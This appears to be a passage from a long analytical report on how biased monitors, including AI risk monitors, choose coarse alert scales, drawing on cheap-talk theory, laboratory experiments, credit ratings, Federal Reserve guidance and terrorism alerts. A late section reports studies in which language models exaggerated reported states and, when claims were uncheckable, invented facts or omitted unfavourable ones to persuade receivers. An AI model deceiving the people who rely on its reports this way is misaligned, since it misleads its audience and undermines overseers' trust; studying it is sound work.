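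Harbaugh and Rasmusen prove that exact grading is never the most informative option when applying to be graded is voluntary and costly. Among the environmental labels they examined in OECD countries, only 5 of 174 voluntary labels had exact grades or more than a few levels, whereas all five mandatory labels did. A developer that rates its own models doesn't need to attract applicants, so this reason for coarse grading applies mainly to outside evaluators.

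### A monitor that pays for its information

A monitor may have nothing finer to report because it chose not to investigate more closely. Pei proves that a sender reports everything it learns if it must spend resources to gather information and the receiver can't observe its investigation. The sender has no reason to spend resources learning a distinction it plans to hide.

With equally likely states and squared losses, each level in Pei's main example is wider than the one below it by

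4b/(1 − 12c),

where c is the cost of learning the state almost exactly. Such knowledge is worth 1/12 to the audience, so 12c is its cost as a share of its value. If this share is 48% and the bias is 0.05, each level must be 0.385 wider than the one below. Three levels no longer fit, so the monitor investigates only whether the state is above or below 0.308, and truthfully reports the answer.

This monitor is ignorant partly because it is biased. If the bias were zero, the formula would set no limit on the number of levels. An auditor who inspected the monitor's files would find that it had withheld nothing, and might wrongly conclude that suspicion played no part.

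The result fails if the audience can see how the monitor investigates. Looking less closely might then change how the audience reacts, so the monitor may gather information it can't credibly pass on.

### Test 1: Do the levels widen in the direction of the suspected bias?

If suspicion of alarmism limits a scale, its levels should get wider towards the serious end under the widening rule. An unbiased monitor limited to a few levels would make them equally wide if all states were equally likely.

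To apply the test, one has to measure each level's width by how much the audience's preferred reaction changes from one end to the other. If the audience wants the same increase in precautions for each tenfold increase in deaths, the levels between cutoffs at 1, 10 and 100 deaths are equally wide, even though the second spans ten times as many deaths as the first.

Levels can also widen because serious states are rare. Harbaugh and Rasmusen calculate the best two-level scale for an unbiased certifier when the likelihood of a state falls in a straight line to zero at the top of the range. The cutoff is at 0.382, so the upper level covers over 60% of the range. Someone who wrongly assumed all states were equally likely would infer a bias of 0.059 from this cutoff. The evaluator that publishes exact grades only for the safest developers would also look like an alarmist, because all its detail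 is at the low-risk end.

Costly information can reverse the pattern. With a bias of 0.05, Pei's formula gives levels that narrow towards the serious end if c is between 0.1 and 1/6. When c is 0.15, for example, a two-level scale has its cutoff at 0.625. The monitor then loses more from investigating than it gains from a better-informed audience, so it would be better off if nobody listened. It investigates only because people react to its labels, and choosing them blindly would be worse still. The reversal therefore seems unlikely in practice, although Pei finds it can also occur with other cost formulas.

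### Test 2: Does the audience respond to differences within a level?

If people react differently to a score of 20 and a score of 45, the two scores mean different things to them, even if the official scale puts both in the same level. But this follows only if the announcements caused the difference in reactions. Investors may have learned from other sources that one AI system is more dangerous than another, and would then react differently whatever the monitor said.

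On 26 April 1982, the credit rating agency Moody's refined its scale for the first time in 73 years, according to *The Independent Impact of Credit Rating Changes* (Liu, Seyyed and Smith, 1999). *The Information Value of Bond Ratings* (Kliger and Sarig, 2000) reports that Moody's did so for all bonds at once, without warning and without any change in the underlying risks. This made the change an unusually clean experiment. The value of a company's debt rose when the finer rating was better than investors had expected and fell when it was worse. Investors therefore believed distinctions that the old scale had not made, which suggests that, at least by 1982, disbelief was not what kept the scale coarse.

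An AI monitor could run a similar experiment by splitting one of its levels. In the worked case, it might split the high level, which runs from 0.467 to 1, at its midpoint of 0.733. If the audience took the new labels at face value, it would react as if the risk were 0.600 or 0.867. The monitor would then start using the higher label for any risk above 0.683, the audience would begin to discount that label, and all the cutoffs would drift downwards. Eventually the monitor would stop using "low", leaving three levels under different names. If suspicion were not what limited the number of levels, the audience would keep reacting to the four labels in four different ways.

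An immediate reaction like the one in 1982 is therefore weaker evidence than a lasting one. A lack of reaction is also hard to interpret, because the audience may believe the finer report but have no different response available.

### Test 3: Are finer figures published, checkable and believed?

A broad level may just summarise exact figures that the monitor publishes alongside it. If outsiders can check those figures and use them in their decisions, the monitor has chosen the broad level for convenience. Publishing the figures isn't enough to show this, because outsiders have no strong reason to believe figures they can't check, and if they all ignore figures they can check, their attention may be limited.

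A scale can be coarse even when exact figures are credible, as appliance labels show. The voluntary Energy Star label shows only that a product uses less energy than a set limit, although an outside laboratory has measured how much it uses. The mandatory EnergyGuide label gives the exact figure.

This test can mislead if the figures measure something other than the state. An outside laboratory may be able to confirm that an AI system solved 62% of a set of hacking problems, but it can't confirm in the same way how seriously the public should take that result. The audience may therefore believe the exact percentage but only a broad statement about the danger.

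### Test 4: Does the scale get finer when suspicion falls?

One can look for an event that reduced suspicion without changing the available responses or the quality of the measurements, such as a monitor publishing its funding sources. *Seller-paid Ratings* (Kovbasyuk, 2022) models a rater paid by the seller of a product. The ratings can be exact if the payments are public, but if they are private, the seller tends to pay more for high ratings and the ratings become coarse. If a monitor's scale became finer after such payments became public, it was probably coarse because of suspicion.

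If nothing changes, the test is inconclusive, because a new level starts out very narrow and the two sides may keep using the old, coarser scale. Kovbasyuk finds that even when payments are public, a rater facing competition would offer a contract that puts all products below some threshold in one broad category.

A scale may even become finer when trust falls. In Gáti and Handlan's model, when the public considers the central bank less accurate, it reacts less to the bank's statements, so the bank words them more precisely. They tested this prediction against the two to nine alternative statements that Federal Reserve staff drafted before policy meetings. Staff drafted more alternatives when newspapers reported more uncertainty about monetary policy, but this result did not hold up in a second analysis. The bank's precision was more strongly linked to its own confidence, and its language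 became more precise when policymakers expressed less uncertainty. If an AI monitor's scale becomes finer, the monitor may therefore have better measurements, or the public may trust it more or less than before.

### Test 5: Do announcements cluster just past a cutoff?

Suppose a monitor with a bias of 0.05 publishes a scale of three equal levels, with cutoffs at 0.333 and 0.667, and the audience takes it at face value. The audience reacts at 0.167, 0.500 or 0.833.

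1. The reaction midway between those to "low" and "middle" is 0.333.
2. The monitor wants that reaction when the state is 0.283, so it reports "middle" from 0.283 instead of 0.333.
3. By the same reasoning, it reports "high" from 0.617 instead of 0.667.

It therefore exaggerates in 10% of states. The share of "middle" reports doesn't change, because the monitor adds as many at the bottom of the level as it removes at the top.

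If the monitor also has to publish a score that justifies the level, it may add 0.05 whenever the state falls just short of a cutoff. At the 0.333 cutoff, this would leave no scores between 0.283 and 0.333 and twice as many as usual between 0.333 and 0.383. In 100 announcements, an honest monitor would have about five scores in each band, while this one would have none in the lower band and about ten in the upper. Ten announcements would be far too few to tell the two apart. A reassuring monitor's scores would cluster just below the cutoffs instead.

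Clustering is evidence of exaggeration, but it doesn't show that suspicion has made the scale coarse. Biswas, Koufopoulos and Thakor (2024), in *Can information imprecision be valuable?*, stress that inflated ratings are too high on average, which requires naive investors, while coarse ratings are vague but correct on average. In the example, the audience would eventually notice that "middle" starts at 0.283 and lower its reaction to 0.450. The monitor would then lower its cutoff to 0.246, and so on until the real cutoffs were 0.133 and 0.467. The audience would by then know what each label meant, but the labels would contradict their official definitions in 40% of states, so an auditor who relied on those definitions would think the exaggeration had become much worse.

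Honest announcements can cluster too. If a danger grows gradually and the monitor announces it as soon as it reaches a cutoff, every announcement will concern a danger just past a cutoff. Developers may also adjust their systems to fall just short of a level that would bring new duties.

### Test 6: Does each level match a distinct response?

Listing what each part of the audience does at each level can show whether the designers need more levels. They don't if every level leads to a different action and nobody has an action in between. OpenAI gives this kind of reason for its two levels.

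The answer depends on whose responses one lists, because a scale that perfectly fits a regulator's two legal powers may still leave out information that investors and users could use.

It also matters whether the responses came before the scale. If a legislature has only ever heard two levels from a monitor, it may well write two rules, one for each. The coarse scale would then have caused the match, whatever made the scale coarse. Even if the responses came first, the match doesn't show that the monitor reports honestly. In the yes-or-no case, a biased monitor puts its one cutoff where it wants the government to act, which may be well below the level at which the government would choose to act.

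### Observations that fit both explanations

Some facts that people might cite as evidence are compatible with both a forced scale and a chosen one.

| Observation | If suspicion forces the scale | If the monitor chooses it |
|---|---|---|
| The scale has only two levels | A constant bias between 0.083 and 0.25 allows no more | The audience can only act or not act |
| The monitor has no finer information | It didn't pay for results that nobody would believe | Its instruments can't measure more precisely |
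| It keeps its exact results confidential | Publishing figures that nobody can check would achieve nothing | Publishing them would discourage participation or help attackers |
| The most serious level is the widest | The audience suspects alarmism | Serious states are rare |

Credit ratings show how hard it can be to tell a forced scale from a chosen one, even with far more data than AI alerts will provide. Agencies use only about two dozen categories, although the probability of default can take any value. Goel and Thakor (2015), in *Information reliability and welfare*, explain this as cheap talk. The agency cares about both investors and the companies it rates, so it is tempted to inflate its ratings, and only broad categories are credible.

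In Biswas and colleagues' model, by contrast, investors would believe exact ratings, but the agency may earn more by giving good and middling companies the same rating. Middling companies can then borrow more cheaply, and more companies pay for a rating. If the fee is low enough, the cheaper debt also lets middling companies keep enough profit to make extra effort worthwhile, so they are more likely to repay.

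Competition between agencies doesn't settle whether a coarse scale is forced or chosen. In Goel and Thakor's model, competition can make ratings coarser. In Biswas and colleagues' model, it can make them coarser or finer, depending on how profitable the borrowers' projects are. Of the studies that Biswas and colleagues cite, two found that competition made ratings more informative and one found the opposite.

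The same is true of a pattern that looks like plain exaggeration. Before the financial crisis of 2007–2009, a leading rating agency often departed from its own model in ways that put more securities in the top category, and the securities it had raised the most were later downgraded the most. Biswas and colleagues, who credit this finding to Griffin and Tang, argue that it also fits their own theory, in which agencies group middling borrowers with good ones during a boom and separate them in a downturn.

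## Checking the theory against laboratory experiments

In a laboratory, the experimenter sets the monitor's bias, which outsiders can only guess for a real monitor. One participant, the sender, plays the monitor and sees the state. Another, the receiver, plays the audience, reads the sender's message and chooses a reaction. Each earns more the closer the reaction is to the one they want, so the theory makes a definite prediction about how much the receiver can learn. People communicate less when the bias is larger, but most communicate more than the theory allows.

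### How much senders reveal

Dickhaut, McCabe and Mukherji (1995), in *An experimental study of strategic information transmission*, ran the first direct test. The sender could name one of four states or any unbroken range of them. Four senders and four receivers played twelve rounds in randomly reshuffled pairs. As the bias grew, messages became less informative and receivers' actions matched the state less often, although the difference in matching between neighbouring bias levels was weak. The most informative equilibrium did not explain the results.

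With so few states, it is hard to tell whether a receiver is using the message. A receiver who finds the message uninformative should choose 2 or 3, and may lean towards whichever is nearer to it. Cai and Wang (2003), in *Overcommunication and Bounded Rationality in Strategic Information Transmission Games*, therefore used the states 1, 3, 5, 7 and 9 and let receivers choose any whole number from 1 to 9. Their participants were mostly undergraduates at the University of California, Los Angeles. Roles changed at random from round to round, and no two people were paired twice.

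The biases were 0.5, 1.2, 2 and 4. If each state counts as two units wide, the scale is ten units long, so a bias of 0.5 corresponds to the 0.05 in the worked case and a bias of 4 corresponds to 0.4. At 0.5, the bias is less than half the distance between neighboring states, so the theory allows exact reports, as in Wolitzky's example. At 1.2 it allows two levels, one for states 1 and 3 and one for the rest. At 2 the low level contains only state 1, and at 4 receivers should ignore every report.

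The table compares the theory's predictions with the results of the three main sessions. A correlation of 1 means two quantities rise exactly in step, and 0 means they are unrelated.

| Bias | Levels in theory | State and message: theory, actual | State and reaction: theory, actual | Receivers' average points: theory, actual |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 5 | 1.00, 0.92 | 1.00, 0.88 | 110.0, 101.8 |
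| 1.2 | 2 | 0.75, 0.90 | 0.87, 0.83 | 95.4, 93.5 |
| 2 | 2 | 0.50, 0.73 | 0.71, 0.62 | 87.4, 83.7 |
| 4 | 1 | 0, 0.39 | 0, 0.21 | 71.6, 65.8 |

Senders told more of the truth than the theory predicts at every bias above 0.5, and receivers trusted them more than predicted. At the largest bias, the correlation between message and reaction was 0.54, while the theory predicts zero. But reactions followed the state no more closely than predicted at a bias of 1.2, and less closely at 2. The extra truth in the messages didn't improve the receivers' decisions, because senders and receivers often misjudged each other.

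At a bias of 4, senders said "9" in 332 of 580 messages. When they said "9", the state averaged 5.96 and receivers' reactions averaged 6.61. When they said "5", the state averaged 3.25 and reactions averaged 4.29. Receivers discounted both messages, but by too little to match the average state.

Cai and Wang also calculated how many points receivers would have earned by treating the messages differently in the session where 32 people played 31 rounds at this bias. A receiver who believed every message would have earned 58.2 points a round, one who ignored every message 71.6, and one who discounted the messages by the best possible amount 76.6. Knowing how far to discount the messages would therefore have earned a receiver five points a round more than ignoring them, while believing them all would have earned over thirteen fewer.

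The receivers' loss was less consistent than the extra communication. In two further sessions with gentler penalties for missing the target, senders still revealed more than the theory predicts, but receivers at the largest bias earned about the predicted amount. In one of these sessions, receivers earned slightly more than predicted at biases of 1.2 and 2. In one of the two, the computer also showed the sender a random state instead of the true one in 10% of rounds. This made no visible difference, which counts against the idea that receivers simply defer to someone who knows more.

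*Pinocchio's Pupil* (Wang, Spezio and Camerer, 2010) repeated the game with five states and biases of 0, 1 and 2 while a camera tracked the senders' eyes. Senders again revealed more than the theory predicts. They looked much less at the receiver's payoffs than at their own, and their pupils widened more when they told bigger lies. Senders' messages, combined with where they had looked, predicted the true state about twice as often as should be possible under the theory. Receivers with the same information could have earned 16–21% more. *Cheap Talk Games* (Hsieh and Wang, 2016) found similar behaviour among Taiwanese participants, both in this game and in a three-state version.

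### What has held up across experiments

Blume, Lai and Lim (2017) surveyed this literature in a paper with the same title as Crawford and Sobel's. They conclude that subjects have systematically communicated more than the theory predicts since the earliest experiments with one sender and one receiver.

One exception to the honesty seen in the other experiments is *Can there be a market for cheap-talk information?* (Cabrales, Feri and colleagues, 2016), in which participants could sell information to each other. Sellers gave poor information even when they earned nothing by doing so, and the market collapsed. The deceptive sellers tended to be people who had behaved enviously or selfishly in another game. An AI evaluator that sells its ratings might therefore not be as honest as participants in the other experiments, although students in an auction are very different from a professional evaluator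 with a reputation to protect.

Adding a second audience changes what senders reveal in the direction theory predicts. In a two-state experiment by Battaglini and Makarov, some senders who could not credibly inform either receiver in private told the truth in public. In other versions, adding a second receiver ended truthful communication with the first. Farrell and Gibbons described these two effects as mutual discipline and subversion.

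The available words also matter, which the theory does not predict. Blume, Lai and Lim describe an experiment by Wood in which senders could name one of five states. Receivers learned more when senders could also use three vaguer messages, such as "the state is 1, 2, or 3". Serra-Garcia, van Damme and Potters ran an experiment with three states, in which a leader had a reason to hide the difference between the middle and high states. Leaders who had only precise words often said "high" in the middle state. When vague words were available, leaders used them in the middle state and told the truth in the other two. A vague word therefore revealed the middle state, but followers did not notice. An alert scale that offers a broad label alongside exact ones may lead to fewer false statements than one that forces the monitor to name a figure.

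### Why people communicate too much

One explanation is that people dislike lying. The widening pupils are consistent with guilt, but Blume, Lai and Lim note that they could equally reflect the mental effort of deceiving someone. Also, only 2 of the 32 participants in Cai and Wang's long session told the truth in most of their rounds as sender. Cai and Wang calculate that a sender who always told the truth would have earned 22.8 points a round, compared with 50.3 for the best strategy.

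A different explanation is that people follow the spiral of exaggeration and discounting for only a step or two. With a bias of 4, the steps are as follows.

1. A naive sender tells the truth, and a naive receiver believes it.
2. A sender who expects belief adds 4, or as much as the scale allows, and so says "5" in state 1, "7" in state 3 and "9" in all higher states. A receiver who expects this reacts to "5" at 1, to "7" at 3 and to "9" at 7, the average of the three states behind it.
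3. A sender who expects that discount says "9" in every state, and a receiver who expects this ignores the message and chooses 5.

Cai and Wang assigned people to a type if their behavior matched it in more than about 60% of their rounds. Among senders, 2 were naive, 8 were one step ahead, 10 were two steps ahead, 4 chose the best response to how receivers actually behaved, and 8 fitted no type. Among receivers, 3 believed the messages, 3 subtracted from them, 11 ignored them, 9 chose the best response to how senders actually behaved, and 6 fitted no type. Messages convey information in a mixed population like this because some people have not reached the end of the spiral. As Lafky, Lai and Lim describe it, each round of reasoning removes some, but not all, of the effect of the truthful starting point.

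This account also explains why "9" was so common. People who start from the truth and exaggerate end up at the top of the scale, whereas equilibrium theory allows senders to babble with any words. Gordon, Kartik and colleagues reached the same prediction for alarmists in a different way.

A third possibility is that people simply make mistakes. In the version Cai and Wang tested, people know how others behave but sometimes choose badly, and they make a mistake less often when it would reduce their earnings more. This version predicts a correlation of 0.18 between state and reaction in the long session, which matches what they found. Its predictions are too low for how closely receivers followed messages (0.40 against an actual 0.53) and for what senders earned (23.5 points against 37.4). The mixture of types came closer on both, with 0.52 and 35.8, but only after Cai and Wang assumed that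 people who fitted no type told the truth as senders, or believed the message as receivers, half the time and otherwise chose at random. A slightly different assumption about these people gave a much worse fit.

The three explanations can all be partly right. In Wood's estimates, honesty and limited reasoning both play a part, but limited reasoning is more important. For a monitor, the difference matters mainly over time. A dislike of lying could last for years, while an audience that fails to think a step further could start doing so after one well-publicised exaggeration.

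### Whether it fades with experience

Cai and Wang saw no learning over 31 rounds. The correlation between message and reaction was 0.50 in the first five rounds and 0.56 in the last six. Receivers' average earnings fell from 67.8 points to 61.6, further below what they could have earned by ignoring every message. This drop could have been due to chance.

Their participants met each partner once and saw only the results of their own games. Participants in a 2001 experiment by Blume, DeJong and colleagues had more to learn from, because they played 60 rounds with the same small group and saw a summary of how all the senders had behaved. Cai and Wang report that senders in that experiment became less truthful and receivers less gullible, but some excess communication remained. In one of the games, senders in the most favourable state still got their preferred reaction every time in the last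 five rounds, although no equilibrium allows this. Other senders did not imitate them often enough to destroy the receivers' trust.

The experiment closest to a finely graded alert scale is one by Minozzi and Woon, which Blume, Lai and Lim also describe. The state was a whole number from −100 to 100, and two senders with private biases each reported a number from −150 to 150. The receiver mostly averaged the two reports. Senders exaggerated from the start, though less than models of limited reasoning predict. They exaggerated more as the rounds went on, and communication broke down.

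So the excess can last until people see how senders behave across many cases, and then it tends to fade. The public hears few AI alerts and seldom learns the true state afterwards, so it is closer to Cai and Wang's participants than to those who saw everyone's record. If the public learns slowly, it would keep believing an honest monitor's detailed reports for longer, but it would believe an exaggerating monitor's reports for just as long.

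### When senders can commit or receivers can check

Guillaume Fréchette, Alessandro Lizzeri and Jacopo Perego ran an experiment that varied both commitment and whether claims could be checked. The theory predicts that commitment leads the sender to reveal more when claims can't be checked and less when they can. In Kamenica and Gentzkow's example of a prosecutor and a judge, if nobody can check what the prosecutor says, the judge learns nothing from him without commitment and something with it.

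Suppose the prosecutor can't lie but can stay silent. Without commitment, he proves guilt whenever he can, so the judge takes silence to mean innocence and learns whether each defendant is guilty. If he could commit, he would do better by promising to stay silent about all 30 guilty defendants and 30 of the innocent ones, and to prove the innocence of the other 40. The judge would then convict all 60 and would know less than without the commitment.

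In Frechette (2017), commitment increased the information senders conveyed when claims were uncheckable and reduced it when claims were checkable, as the theory predicts. Senders learned to exploit commitment, and they gave more information when the receiver demanded more before acting. Senders also conveyed more information, and receivers responded more to it, when claims were checkable.

However, senders conveyed more information than the theory predicts when claims were checkable and less when they were not. The shortfall can be reconciled with Cai and Wang's results because commitment raises the amount of information that the theory predicts, which leaves more room to fall short. Cai and Wang's participants also fell short at the smallest bias, where the theory predicts perfect communication. People seem to respond to incentives in the direction the theory predicts, but less strongly.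 A binding rule should therefore make a monitor more credible, but probably by less than the calculations for full commitment suggest.

### Language models as senders and receivers

Two studies from 2026 replaced the participants with large language models. In *Truthful AI Advisors*, Hasani Balyani, Mousavi Davoudi and colleagues (2026) kept the assumptions of the worked case but varied the bias. They fixed the design before collecting any messages from GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite and Llama 3.3 70B. They later added GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 5, Gemini 3.5 Flash and Kimi-K3, which reason at length before answering, and collected 39,569 messages in total.

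Their main measure is the fraction of the information about the state that is carried by the messages, from 0 for babbling to 1 for exact reports. The averages below leave out Llama, which broke the required format in 16% of its answers.

| Bias | Levels in theory | Information in theory | Information in the models' messages |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 7 | 0.53 | 0.96 |
| 0.04 | 4 | 0.33 | 0.91 |
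| 0.08 | 3 | 0.22 | 0.85 |
| 0.12 | 2 | 0.18 | 0.82 |

The models typically reported the state plus their bias, so a model with a bias of 0.04 that was given a state of 0.60 would report 0.64. They never used levels. Telling them to maximise their own payoff or to be honest made almost no difference.

This is like the first step of the human spiral, but it is weak evidence that the models are honest, because the receiver was a statistical program that had learned what each model's messages usually meant. Such a receiver subtracts the bias, so in the worked case a sender facing it would lose 0.0025 by exaggerating steadily and 0.0184 by using the three-level scale. The program also never began to discount messages more heavily, so the models never faced an audience that penalized precision. Hasani Balyani and colleagues say that the results don't show what models would do where vagueness is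 advantageous.

Some models could use levels. When the instructions gave the number of levels that the theory allows, Gemini 3.5 Flash named a correct range in 84–99% of its messages and GPT-5.5 in 65–80%. Claude Sonnet 5 and Kimi-K3 did so in 20–64%, and the four models without extended reasoning almost never did. The formula is standard, so the models may have remembered it instead of deriving it. As a check, the researchers asked for two more levels than the theory allows. Gemini 3.5 Flash still gave a range from the correct scale in 9–35% of messages, and the other models did so in at most 2%.

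*Verification Required* (Mahmud, Bagdasarian and Zilberstein, 2026) had language models play senders (job applicants, insurance claimants and used-car sellers) and the receivers who screen them. Each sender knew 12 or 24 facts, half of them checkable, and could state or omit any of them. The receiver could pay for a limited number of checks, and senders faced a penalty if a reliable check exposed a lie. Five models played both roles: GPT-5-mini, Grok 4.1 Fast, Kimi K2 Thinking, Gemini 3 Flash and GPT-4.1 mini.

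Models that were skilled at persuading were mostly not as skilled at judging. Kimi K2 Thinking scored 0.52 on average as a sender but 0.38 as a receiver, while Gemini 3 Flash scored 0.45 as a sender and 0.55 as a receiver. Senders also adjusted their lies to what receivers could check. With 12 facts, for example, Grok's distortion score was 0.20 for checkable facts and 0.38 for uncheckable ones.

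The researchers then kept Grok as the sender and GPT-5-mini as the receiver and changed only the rules. When Grok could say anything and nobody could check it, it invented and exaggerated far more. When the receiver could see the truth of anything Grok disclosed, Grok largely stopped inventing things and left out unfavourable facts instead. GPT-5-mini judged the facts most accurately under full disclosure, less accurately with partial checks, and least accurately with no checks. It also doubted more true statements as claims became harder to check.

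Language models exaggerated by a small, predictable amount in one study and invented facts in the other. The tasks differ in many ways, but one likely reason is that senders in the first study gained from only a slightly higher reaction, while those in the second gained from inflating some facts as far as the receiver would believe. A company that used a model to draft its risk announcements could not assume the model would be truthful regardless of its instructions, and would have to check what those instructions reward.

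### Publishing a finer scale than the theory allows

If a monitor ignored the theory and published exact scores, people might believe them. The harm to the audience would depend on how far the monitor exaggerated. In the worked case, the audience's loss is 0.0159 with the three-level scale, but it would be only 0.0024 if the audience took exact scores at face value and the monitor added 0.05 to each. Believing exact scores would leave the audience better off than with three levels if the exaggeration stayed below about 0.13, and better off than with no announcements if it stayed below about 0.33. With a small bias, then, both the monitor and the audience can do better than in equilibrium if the monitor publishes exact scores and the audience believes them.

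This arrangement fails when the audience is divided. Suppose most listeners have learned to subtract 0.10, and the monitor adds 0.15 so that they react as it wishes. The sceptics lose 0.0025. The people who still believe the scores overreact by 0.15 in most states and lose 0.0203, more than they would on the three-level scale. The monitor's bias has not changed, but the sceptics' discounting has made its reports worse for everyone who trusts them. Cai and Wang's receivers were divided in this way, and the few who believed their senders did worse as a result.

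Finer levels than the theory allows may therefore work for a while, to the detriment of listeners who believe too much. This is another reason not to rely on people's immediate reactions when a monitor splits a level. They may react differently to the two halves because they trust the new labels too much, as Cai and Wang's receivers did with the messages at a bias of 4.

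## Checking the theory against interest-rate, terrorism, health and stock announcements

Central banks, terrorism officials, the World Health Organization and stockbrokers all make important announcements in broad terms, and critics have accused each of wanting a stronger or weaker reaction than its audience would choose. Outside the laboratory, the evidence comes from how they used their scales and how people responded. In most of these cases, suspicion of the announcer explains how people read the labels better than it explains the number of labels.

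### Why the Federal Reserve might only be believed in ranges

Stein (1989) used Crawford and Sobel's theory to explain why the Federal Reserve, the US central bank, was vague about its future policy. The Fed would like to manipulate what people expect, so it can't credibly announce its precise goals, but it can credibly announce ranges that contain them. Conlon's *Can the government talk cheap?* sets out the model roughly as follows.

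1. In each of two periods, the Fed wants the interest rate to be zero (on a scale where zero is its normal level) and the exchange rate to be at a target, T. The public knows the first goal but not T.
2. The Fed has one tool, the money supply in the second period. More money raises the exchange rate but lowers the interest rate, so the Fed compromises and plans a money supply of T/2.
3. The exchange rate in the first period depends on what people expect the Fed to do later. It reaches T only if they expect a money supply of T, which is twice what the Fed is planning.
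4. A Fed with a target of T therefore wants people to believe that its target is 2T.

This bias grows with the state, like that of the institute that counts harm to people abroad, but it is much larger. Suppose the target is equally likely to be anywhere from −1 to 1. If a₁, a₂ and so on are the cutoffs above zero, indifference at each cutoff requires

aᵢ₊₁ = 6aᵢ − aᵢ₋₁.

With two ranges on each side of zero, the cutoffs are at −1/6, 0 and 1/6. A Fed with a target of 0.10 wants people to believe 0.20. If it truthfully announces the range from 0 to 1/6, people believe 0.083, which is too low by 0.117. If it announces the range from 1/6 to 1, they believe 0.583, which is too high by 0.383. Because a Fed that wants to lie "has to tell big lies, rather than small ones", as Stein puts it, this Fed does better by telling the truth.

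As with the institute, the number of ranges has no limit, but extra ranges help the public little. The public's loss is 0.333 if the Fed says nothing, 0.083 if it announces only whether its target is above or below zero, and 0.049 if it uses the four ranges above. Even infinitely many ranges would reduce the loss only to 0.048.

Oh and Garfinkel, in *Strategic Considerations in Monetary Policy with Private Information*, reached a similar conclusion by assuming a different motive. Their central bank wants the economy to produce more than its natural level of output, which it can achieve only through unexpected inflation. It also privately forecasts the demand for money, which affects inflation. Since the bank would like people to expect too little inflation, they can't take its forecast at face value, and the bank would expect to be better off with no private information. The public later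 learns the actual demand for money but not the bank's forecast, so it can't tell a lie from an honest mistake. An audience would have the same difficulty with an AI warning that turned out to be wrong.

### The objection that beliefs would have to jump

Conlon objects that Stein's model needs something to stop the Fed from making other announcements. A Fed with a target of 0.10 could announce a range of 0.10 to 0.30. If people took the middle of that range, they would believe 0.20, exactly as the Fed wished. They would eventually recognize this, and the ranges would unravel as exact reports do. Preventing this unraveling would require people's beliefs to jump from 0.083 to 0.583 in response to slightly different announcements, never landing in between. Conlon finds such jumps implausible, and considers cheap talk more realistic when the audience has only a few separate actions to choose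 from.

Haubrich's *Vagueness, Credibility, and Government Policy* illustrates the problem with a bank regulator. The regulator's preferred level of risk is equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 1, and the bank wants to take 1/24 more risk than that. In the worked case's terms, the regulator is a reassuring monitor with a bias of about −0.042. It can credibly call its preferred risk "low" (below 0.500), "medium" (0.500 to 0.833) or "high" (above 0.833). This bias allows at most three levels, because a fourth would have no width.

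Suppose the regulator's preferred risk is "medium", but it announces a range from 0.417 to 0.833. If the bank takes this at face value, it lowers its risk from 0.708 to 0.667. The three-level scale survives only if the bank responds to the unfamiliar range in a way the regulator would dislike, for example by deciding that something has gone badly wrong and becoming far too cautious. Haubrich adds that with many banks, some might respond drastically and others hardly at all. Their average response would then change smoothly, and the regulator could fine-tune it. He concludes that cheap talk is an "intriguing, but not entirely compelling" justification for vagueness.

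The equilibrium is still possible despite these objections. In the worked case, if the monitor picks scores at random within each range, the audience's reaction jumps from 0.300 at a score of 46 to 0.733 at 47. That jump is reasonable if the audience knows how the monitor uses its scores, and different tastes for risk wouldn't smooth it as long as everyone understood the scores in the same way. But it is hard to see how the general public would learn that 46 and 47 mean such different things, particularly from a monitor that makes few announcements.

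Named levels may help, because people expect a change of level to matter. A designer relying on them would have to be careful with comments such as "near the top of High". If listeners adjusted their reactions slightly in response to such comments, the monitor could fine-tune those reactions again.

### What markets did when the Fed was precise

The Fed has become far less secretive since Stein wrote. In 1989 it published its policy committee's instructions after a delay of about seven weeks, and legislators wanted to force it to publish them immediately. Since early 1995, as Haubrich notes, it has announced policy changes on the day it makes them. In 2011 it said that rates would stay low "at least through mid-2013".

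Lakdawala, Seo and Shim (2026), in *On the optimal precision of central bank communication*, give a reason for a central bank to be vague even if it doesn't want to mislead anyone. The more precisely the Fed describes the future path of interest rates, the more investors rely on what it says, and the more sharply bond prices move when the outlook changes. Many households own long-term bonds, directly or through pension funds, so these price movements change their wealth and spending. Lakdawala compares this to a lunch appointment, according to Wake Forest University. Someone who promises to arrive around noon can turn up at 12:10 without causing trouble, but someone who promises 12:02 will make the other person anxious.

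In the model, precision also helps people tell a temporary change in interest rates from a lasting one. The bank should therefore be precise when people are unsure whether a single change will last, and less precise when they are trying to guess where rates will go over several years.

The researchers studied how the US government bond market moved around Fed announcements from 1994 to 2025. The market reacted more strongly to news about future rates when the guidance was more precise. This is hard to reconcile with the idea that investors' suspicion limits the Fed to broad statements, because suspicious investors would discount the extra precision. The result doesn't prove that the Fed was ever vague to keep markets calm.

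The modern Fed's statements about future interest rates also don't refute Stein. The Fed sets the rate itself, so such a statement is partly a promise, and anyone can later see whether the Fed kept it. In Stein's model, the Fed talks about a private goal that nobody else can observe. An AI monitor that announces how dangerous a system is resembles the Fed in Stein's model more than the modern Fed, unless the monitor also announces what it will do.

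Other explanations of central banks' vagueness, such as Gáti and Handlan's, also don't rely on bias. Morris and Shin (2007) argue in *Optimal communication* that anyone addressing a group often has to choose between conveying precise information and making sure everyone understands it the same way.

In June 2026, the Fed deliberately became less precise. Saphir (2026) reported in *Fed chief Warsh skips rate-path 'dot,' launches communications review* that the new chairman, Kevin Warsh, did not submit his own interest-rate projection and began a review of the Fed's communications. His first policy statement was less than half as long as his predecessor's last one, according to Global Finance's *Fed Scraps Forward Guidance Under Chair Kevin Warsh*. Warsh said giving a projection was "not helpful in the conduct of policy". He did not say that people had stopped believing the projections, and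 the committee's other members still submitted theirs.

ABC News' *A quieter Federal Reserve could mean volatile markets, higher rates* (2026) raised the opposite concern to that of Lakdawala and colleagues. Both concerns could be valid, because if the Fed says less in advance, investors will have less guidance to overreact to, but its decisions will surprise them more often.

The evidence fairly strongly suggests that the Fed chose the scale it has used since 1994. It had used more precise language, investors had responded to it, and the Fed then decided to say less. The secrecy of the 1980s is harder to explain, because the Fed said so little that nobody could observe how people would have responded to a more precise statement.

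### The colour-coded terrorism scale

In March 2002, the White House introduced a terrorism alert scale with five colours: green for low risk, blue for guarded, yellow for elevated, orange for high and red for severe. *Color Bind* (Shapiro and Cohen, 2007) reports that the alert level never fell below yellow between then and mid-2007 and rose to orange eight times, sometimes for only one industry or a few cities. The government used red once, in August 2006, for flights from Britain. It never used green or blue before it abandoned the scale in 2011, so the level was almost always yellow or orange.

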